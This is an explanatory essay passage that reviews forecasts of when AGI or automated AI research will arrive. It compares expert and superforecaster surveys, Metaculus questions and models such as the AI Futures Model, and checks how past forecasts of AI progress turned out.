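Each respondent makes three estimates. Some give the number of years until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, while others give its chance of existing within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates and average the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent, not the middle respondent's answer.

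AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* combined 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) into a forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, which 774 people answered, the dates were 2037 and 2116. The 50 percent dates had moved earlier since the 2022 survey, by 13 years for HLMI (from 2060) and 48 years for full automation (from 2164). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is the obvious explanation, though the surveys can't confirm it.

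On average, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, by 2027. They thought dates like Amodei's were unlikely but possible. They were more confident about some individual feats, giving at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or write a song that listeners would take for a popular musician's.

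AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and released the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026. One question was when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Benjamin Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey was conducted.

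These surveys are published so long after the fieldwork that they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Nearly all the growth in AI time horizons, which have since reached about a working week, came after researchers answered that survey. A preprint of the 2023 survey appeared within three months, but the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, came out two years after the fieldwork. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one they could cite, and its respondents had answered before the first reasoning models existed.

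### Why tasks and jobs get different dates

The survey put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, although it should come no later, because every occupation is made of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, but the organisers assigned them at random, so differences of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain so large a gap. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the results "full of contradictions".

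Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. Before the question about all labour, respondents forecast when machines will be able to do several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a child psychotherapist, for example, has in mind a specific obstacle that the phrase "every task" includes but doesn't bring to mind. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

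The forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. People who give a probability for a fixed year tend to imply later dates than people who give a year for a fixed probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects amount to 10 to 15 years, even under a single definition. That is about as large as the whole change in HLMI forecasts between 2022 and 2023, but framing can't explain that change because the organisers used both versions of the question in both years.

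Averaging the curves can also make the median jump when only a few respondents change their answers. Suppose 48 percent are sure that AGI will arrive before 2045 and 52 percent are sure that it will arrive after 2090. The average curve stays at 48 percent between those dates, so the median falls after 2090. If 3 percent of respondents switch to the early group, the median falls before 2045. Real answers are less divided, but the median for full automation has been erratic. In the 2016 survey, it was about 120 years away, or around 2136. It moved almost 30 years later by 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year.

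For these reasons, a single median is a poor summary. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations into a range, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. If the two questions describe the same event, this range is the fairest reading of what researchers believed, and it is considerably later than the usually quoted 2047.

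*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found a similar contrast among the American public: 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. The two beliefs are compatible, since many jobs include physical work that an AI capable of such a discovery might not be able to do. But people may also find it easier to imagine AI surpassing a distant scientist than doing a job whose difficulties they know well. Among Anthropic's own staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make such a discovery by 2030, and more than half expected it to be able to do that share of their own work.

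### Who answers

About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The journal version reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about traits the organisers could look up, but they couldn't check the opinions of people who never replied.

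The published curve is an average of probabilities, so the possible effect of nonresponse is easy to estimate. Suppose the 15 percent who answered gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, and the 85 percent who didn't would have given it 40 percent. The true average would be 41.5 percent, and the curve would reach 50 percent some years later than 2047. For it to reach 50 percent by the leaders' dates, the people who didn't answer would have to expect HLMI much sooner than those who did, and nobody has offered a good reason to think so.

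A more basic objection is that publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Researchers know the technology well, but most have never had to make dated predictions and see how they turned out. Panels of forecasters are partly an attempt to fix this.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The experts include computer scientists, people who work in industry, economists and policy researchers, a broader group than the authors whom AI Impacts surveys. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys in which panellists also explain their reasons.

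The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. A footnote paraphrases this more strictly as beating "top human performance", but the institute presents the longer version as its definition.

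LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent and the year at 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80 percent, and the year at 2047.

Those years leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so they are earlier than ordinary medians. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), a 50 percent chance by about 2057, and a 60 percent chance by 2065. This calculation is rough, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The same correction would also move the superforecasters' date later.

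Even the uncorrected 2050 is surprisingly late. LEAP's AGI should arrive well before HLMI, because it doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must do everything more cheaply than people. Yet LEAP's experts in 2026 gave a later date for AGI than published researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The LEAP experts may be more cautious. Their question also mentions "every" occupation, and respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave much later dates when asked about occupations. The date also depends on when a majority of panellists agree that AGI has arrived, which could be a few years after the system exists.

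LEAP's experts expect AI to keep improving in the near term. When the survey opened, the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts therefore expect about twenty years to pass between AI reliably doing a day's programming and AGI, which would also require it to master the rest of office work. A company leader would dispute that gap. The near-term forecasts already look slow, since METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach eight hours about five months after that measurement.

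The experts also disagree widely among themselves. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a panel's forecasts of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts said 81 percent and the least optimistic quarter said 30 percent. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the panel with industry leaders, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

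In one early result, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself, and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* correctly objected that this misreported the answers, because the question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. A forecaster who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens may see no chance that a majority will choose it. The 23 percent figure therefore shouldn't be read as a probability of AGI by 2030. The AGI question avoids this problem because forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree.

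Experts and superforecasters have raised their expectations since the panel began. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average rating hardly changed. These shifts are modest given how very fast AI progressed over those nine months, and 11 percent of participants lowered their rating by more than a level.

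### Metaculus

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site gives more weight to recent forecasts when it combines them. Its figures are therefore never two years out of date. But users choose whether to take part, and many do so because they find AI interesting.

For the question on weak AGI, forecasters predict when somebody will announce a single system that can do four things. It must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize. It must score at least 90 percent on a test of identifying what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours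 of play.

For strong AGI, the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must average at least 90 percent on a set of exam questions from many subjects, with no subject below 75 percent. It must also solve 90 percent of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt and, when connected to a suitable robot, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. Both questions require a single system, not several programs joined together for the purpose.

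Neither list requires a system to do a job. A system could therefore meet every condition for strong AGI without being able to keep a company's accounts for a month, and one capable of most office work could fail to qualify because it made a mistake assembling the Ferrari.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for both questions fell from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, or around 2030. No other group's forecasts are as close to the leaders' timelines. This is partly because several of the tests were already within reach of language models, so they are a poor measure of the remaining distance to AGI in the leaders' sense. But the easy tests can't explain all of such a large fall, because the questions stayed the same.

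### Is AGI always the same distance away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. A date two decades away is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to be held to it, so if people in every decade say "about twenty years", their forecasts are probably not based on evidence about AI.

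The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022. By the 2023 survey it was 24. The first drop was eight years over a six-year period, so the expected date barely changed, but the second was 13 years in a single year. An older poll complicates the trend. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, about 30 years after the poll was taken in 2012 and 2013, though it surveyed different people and used a definition that was easier to meet.

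Researchers surveyed in 2023 put their date 24 years away, and three years later LEAP's experts are also 24 years from theirs. This could be a return to the old pattern of receding dates, but the panels and the targets differ too much to tell. Asking the same LEAP panellists the same AGI question repeatedly would settle it. Musk's repeated prediction of "next year" is a clearer case of a receding date than anything in these surveys.

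### The groups and the leaders compared

The fairest comparison is between LEAP and the leaders who define AGI as AI that can do cognitive work, and their dates differ by about 20 years or more. Differences in definition can't explain much of this gap. LEAP's definition is stricter than OpenAI's charter about how many occupations count, but it is easier to meet than Hassabis's, which requires the highest human creativity. Hassabis still gives a date about two decades earlier than LEAP's. The very late date for full automation shouldn't be compared with the leaders' forecasts, because none of them is about full automation.

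| Group and date of answers | What would arrive | Median | Nearest leader's date | Do the targets match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outdoes strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if it comes before 2100; about 2057 overall | Altman: by January 2029 | Roughly. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" valuable work and sets no limit on cost |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 if it comes before 2100 | Hassabis: late 2028 to late 2029 | Partly. Hassabis also requires the highest creativity |
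| US adults, 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | After 2030 | Amodei: early 2027 to early 2028 | Poorly. Amodei means most fields, not one discovery |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Weak AGI | About 2030 | Legg: some time in 2027 | Partly. Legg's test is much broader |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Strong AGI | About 2030 | Hassabis, at Davos: even odds by the end of 2030 | Partly. Both include physical skill, but Metaculus tests it with one task |
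| Published researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Musk: 2027 at the latest | Poorly. Musk's forecast doesn't mention physical work or cost |
| Published researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | None | No |

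## How do forecasting models arrive at a date?

A forecasting model starts with measurements of AI progress, then makes assumptions about how that progress will continue and how much of it a milestone requires. The most detailed public model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 the group concluded that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. That forecast is close to Amodei's and far from those of most surveyed researchers. But many of the numbers in the model are the group's own guesses, and small changes to some of them move the date by years.

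### Extending a trend

The simplest model assumes that a quantity will keep doubling at a constant rate:

time needed = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target / present value)

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 6 hours at 80 percent success, and the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 333 times longer, or about 8.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take 34 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 46 months if it doubles every 5.5 months. Counting from December 2026, the milestone would arrive in October 2029 or October 2030.

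The target horizon is the hardest number to justify, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can take over a programmer's job. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether the AI would need one of a hundred years.

| Target, at 80 percent success | Doublings from 6 hours | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
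|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.8 | 19 months | 26 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.4 | 34 months | 46 months |
| Three working years | 10.0 | 40 months | 55 months |
| A hundred working years | 15.0 | 60 months | 83 months |

Kokotajlo's two targets differ by a factor of 1,200, but at the faster rate their dates are less than three and a half years apart. When doubling is steady, even a large change in the target moves the date relatively little. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling.

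The formula also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take a person more than half an hour, difficulty for AI rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of that time, as the method requires. But few of the tasks they analysed take a person as long as eight hours, and a working year is 250 times that. METR notes that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be.

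METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in a profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, reaching the same target would take 6.6 more doublings, or another 27 months at the faster rate.

### Biological anchors

Before anyone measured time horizons, forecasters mostly extrapolated computing power to estimate when it would match the brain's. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same approach around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s.

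Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated, in several ways, how much computation it would take to *train* a system comparable to the brain. One estimate was based on the human brain, and another on all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. For comparison, GPT-3, then the leading language model, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Cotra weighted the estimates and calculated when a company could afford enough effective compute to train AGI. Her median was around 2050.

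Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attributes the late date mostly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient each year. This was the main reason effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on one study of image recognition, and said at the time that she had researched this input less than the others.

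An error of that size compounds. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes about 22 years to increase by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase required in Cotra's model. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the same increase takes under 12 years.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model without changing its structure, which moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

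This history gives some support to forecasting from effective compute, but it also shows that such models can produce overconfident forecasts. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. Researchers have since measured the growth rates, but nobody has been able to check her estimates of how much computation AGI needs.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast

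*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and progress then accelerates rapidly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and other members of the team expected the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027, though it was never their shared median, because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

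The accompanying model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could match the output of a company's coding staff if that staff were 30 times as large and every programmer were as good as the company's best and worked 30 times as fast. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, a co-author, the model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last, and September 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant.

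A physicist who writes as titotal objected that the model lacked a strong conceptual justification and hadn't been validated against existing data. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that its authors had never told people to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence too. That is a fair defence of their overall judgement but not of the model. They later found faults in the model themselves, including a bug in how it calculated the speed-up from AI and a hidden assumption that software research doesn't get harder as it advances.

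### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, was released on 30 December 2025. It tracks effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of a company's coding. People and AI then write the code for experiments faster, but the experiments still have to run on a limited supply of chips, which limits how much even unlimited coding labour could speed up research.

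The value of each experiment depends on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1 percent gets about 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute. At first AI replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, which helps little, but the benefit grows quickly once its taste is better than most researchers'.

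Multiplying taste by the volume of experiments gives research effort, *R*, which improves the software:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *R*

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, for example, software that is a hundred times more efficient needs ten times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Better software raises *E*, which improves the AI, and the cycle repeats. Running the model many times with different inputs gives a range of dates.

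The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would match or beat the best human experts at almost any cognitive task, so it is the milestone closest to what Amodei and Hassabis forecast.

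Between the first two milestones, progress depends most on taste. Coding is no longer the bottleneck by then, and more of it only produces experiments that there are not enough chips to run right away. In the December model's median case, better taste alone would not cause runaway progress, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the runs, however, the doublings became faster.

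### Three ways to set the threshold

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. This estimate first came from extending METR's trend until it reached a horizon thought to be long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method, including the possibility that no finite horizon corresponds to the milestone, and added two alternatives.

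They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

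The present uplift is very uncertain, though. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considered this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. If Kokotajlo's other two guesses are right, a present uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

The other alternative uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method extends that relationship and uses a guess of how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

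Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But the agreement is weak evidence, because all three used his own guesses.

The forecasters also concede that they may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

### A year of revisions

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
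|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | The new model expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster, and Kokotajlo lowered the threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | The authors added uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

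The December model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower expected growth in chips and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. Lifland then added about a year and a half to the model's date for an Automated Coder, mainly to allow for mistakes he might have missed and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo added a year.

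By April both medians were about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the simple calculation above, his two changes shorten the wait from 55 months to 34, and most of the difference comes from the doubling time.

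The August medians moved by only about half a year, but the authors disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it had been. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

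### Why the August model gave such a low chance

In the August model, faster programming led to only slightly faster AI progress. Kokotajlo had estimated the coding uplift at about 2, but programming is only part of research, experiments need chips, and better software is only one source of effective compute. Under the assumptions Cotra used to interpret METR's result, AI progress at a pace of 1.7 requires software to improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast as before, and research labour to be four to six times as productive. Few of the model's runs reached that pace by November.

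The December revision had probably made this worse, since it lowered the model's estimate of how much AI would help at this stage. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. METR may also have overestimated AI's contribution, in which case the August model was closer to the truth than it now seems.

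The authors then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
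| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters are calling for a pause, and if companies agreed to one, a later arrival would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

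The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small minority of runs that happened to match METR's estimate, and if the model's structure is wrong, those runs may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons. The date moved later when runs also had to have a pace of 1.2 in May 2026.

Others who took METR's report seriously were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move dates a lot. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agreed that the report was strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research. He thought it was only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

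### Doublings that get faster

The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. It argues that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. In the earlier example, 8.4 doublings of four months each took 34 months. They would take about 23 months if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, and about 49 months if each took 10 percent more.

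The data don't settle which assumption is right. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing this to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. He thought it more likely than not that growth would slow within a year or two. It had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months. Switching his model to a purely exponential trend, with his other inputs unchanged, moved its date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

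METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a February note by Thomas Kwa, reports that this one assumption could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a rival model that has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. He assumed that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of the work in January 2026, which by the slow-step formula makes human effort 1.3 to 2 times as productive.

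In Kwa's model, AI never automates everything and capability never grows faster than exponentially, yet the median date for 99 percent automation of AI research was still 2032. This suggests that forecasts of a date in the early 2030s don't depend on the AI Futures Project's boldest assumptions, although forecasts of 2027 might. However, Kwa's inputs were "basically educated guesses", and the whole exercise took about 15 hours.

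Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens, as climate modellers do. This would help most with inputs that researchers can measure, such as the doubling time and the present uplift, and less with the threshold for an Automated Coder, which will remain a guess until one exists.

### One company's evidence

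The November revision depends heavily on Anthropic. Besides METR's estimate, two of the other methods extend Anthropic's own figures for staff speed-ups and automated tasks, so their agreement on dates around late 2027 doesn't come from independent sources. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

If the true overall pace is 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.24, and the August forecasts would have needed much less revision. Similar access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be the best check.

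Better measurements may not come in time. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would largely have stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether time horizons were doubling at a steady rate or growing ever faster. Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements in November 2026, but they warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

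### Milestones that depend on a preference

Companies will probably never have to choose between their engineers and their coding AI, so outsiders may never know when an Automated Coder has arrived. The choice would also depend on more than ability, since a company might give up its engineers because the AI produces more code overall, even if only people could do the hardest 5 percent of the work. The December model therefore used a stricter test, in which AI working alone on 5 percent of the company's computing power must match the output of all the company's human programmers working without AI. An AI could pass one version of the test well before the other.

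The Superhuman AI Researcher has the same problem, and it is not AGI in any of the leaders' senses, since a system could be superb at AI research and poor at law or medicine. TED-AI is more relevant to the leaders' claims, and the 35 to 65 percent chance of it before 2028 is close to Amodei's forecast. But the model mainly simulates AI research, and its developers call its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough", so the TED-AI forecast is the one the model supports least.

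## How accurate have forecasts been, and do the leaders' interests bias theirs?

Since early 2025, most people who made dated forecasts about AI have underestimated its progress, while company leaders have more often overestimated it. When leaders' short-range forecasts were wrong, they were mostly off by months. It is too early to score most of their AGI forecasts. Leaders gain from short timelines, but some of their mistakes ran against their interests.

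### What people expected and what happened

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many came from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025, so he could grade his own forecasts alongside those of the experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd, higher than most) | 40 percent at the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
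| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd, well above average) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4 percent (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
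| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was by far the worst. The researchers expected the milestone to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be far from having new insights.

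He gives two reasons for his other low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster progress continued. He also tended to expect scores to rise by a fixed amount when he should have expected them to multiply. For example, a score that has risen from 2 percent to 4 percent would next reach 6 and then 8 percent if it rose by the same amount each time, but 8 and then 16 percent if it kept doubling.

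Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. So the finding that "almost everyone" underestimated AI applies mainly to test scores, mathematics and sales.

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, though by Todd's account only a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Applied to Hassabis's latest estimate of two to three years, the rule would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. But a rule that allows a threefold delay is hard to prove wrong. Todd also drew it from forecasts that came due within a year and a half, and nothing shows that it holds for longer ones.

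### A survey that came closer

Forecasters did much better in a survey about the end of 2025 run by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project together reviewed the answers of the survey's 421 respondents.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
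| SWE-bench Verified, real faults in software | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

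The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent soon after the survey opened, and the organisers then updated the starting figures, so many respondents knew the score had already jumped. Even so, this group expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, an optimist on his own panel, later expected by the end of 2026.

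The group was unusual, since most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the results don't suggest that people with short timelines understand AI better. Accuracy about benchmarks is poor evidence for anyone's AGI date, because a person can predict next year's test scores accurately and still think, as Ege Erdil does, that the tests measure little of what AGI requires.

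Even these optimists underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure; the companies' true annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Even from the true starting figure, that would have given $19 billion at most, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

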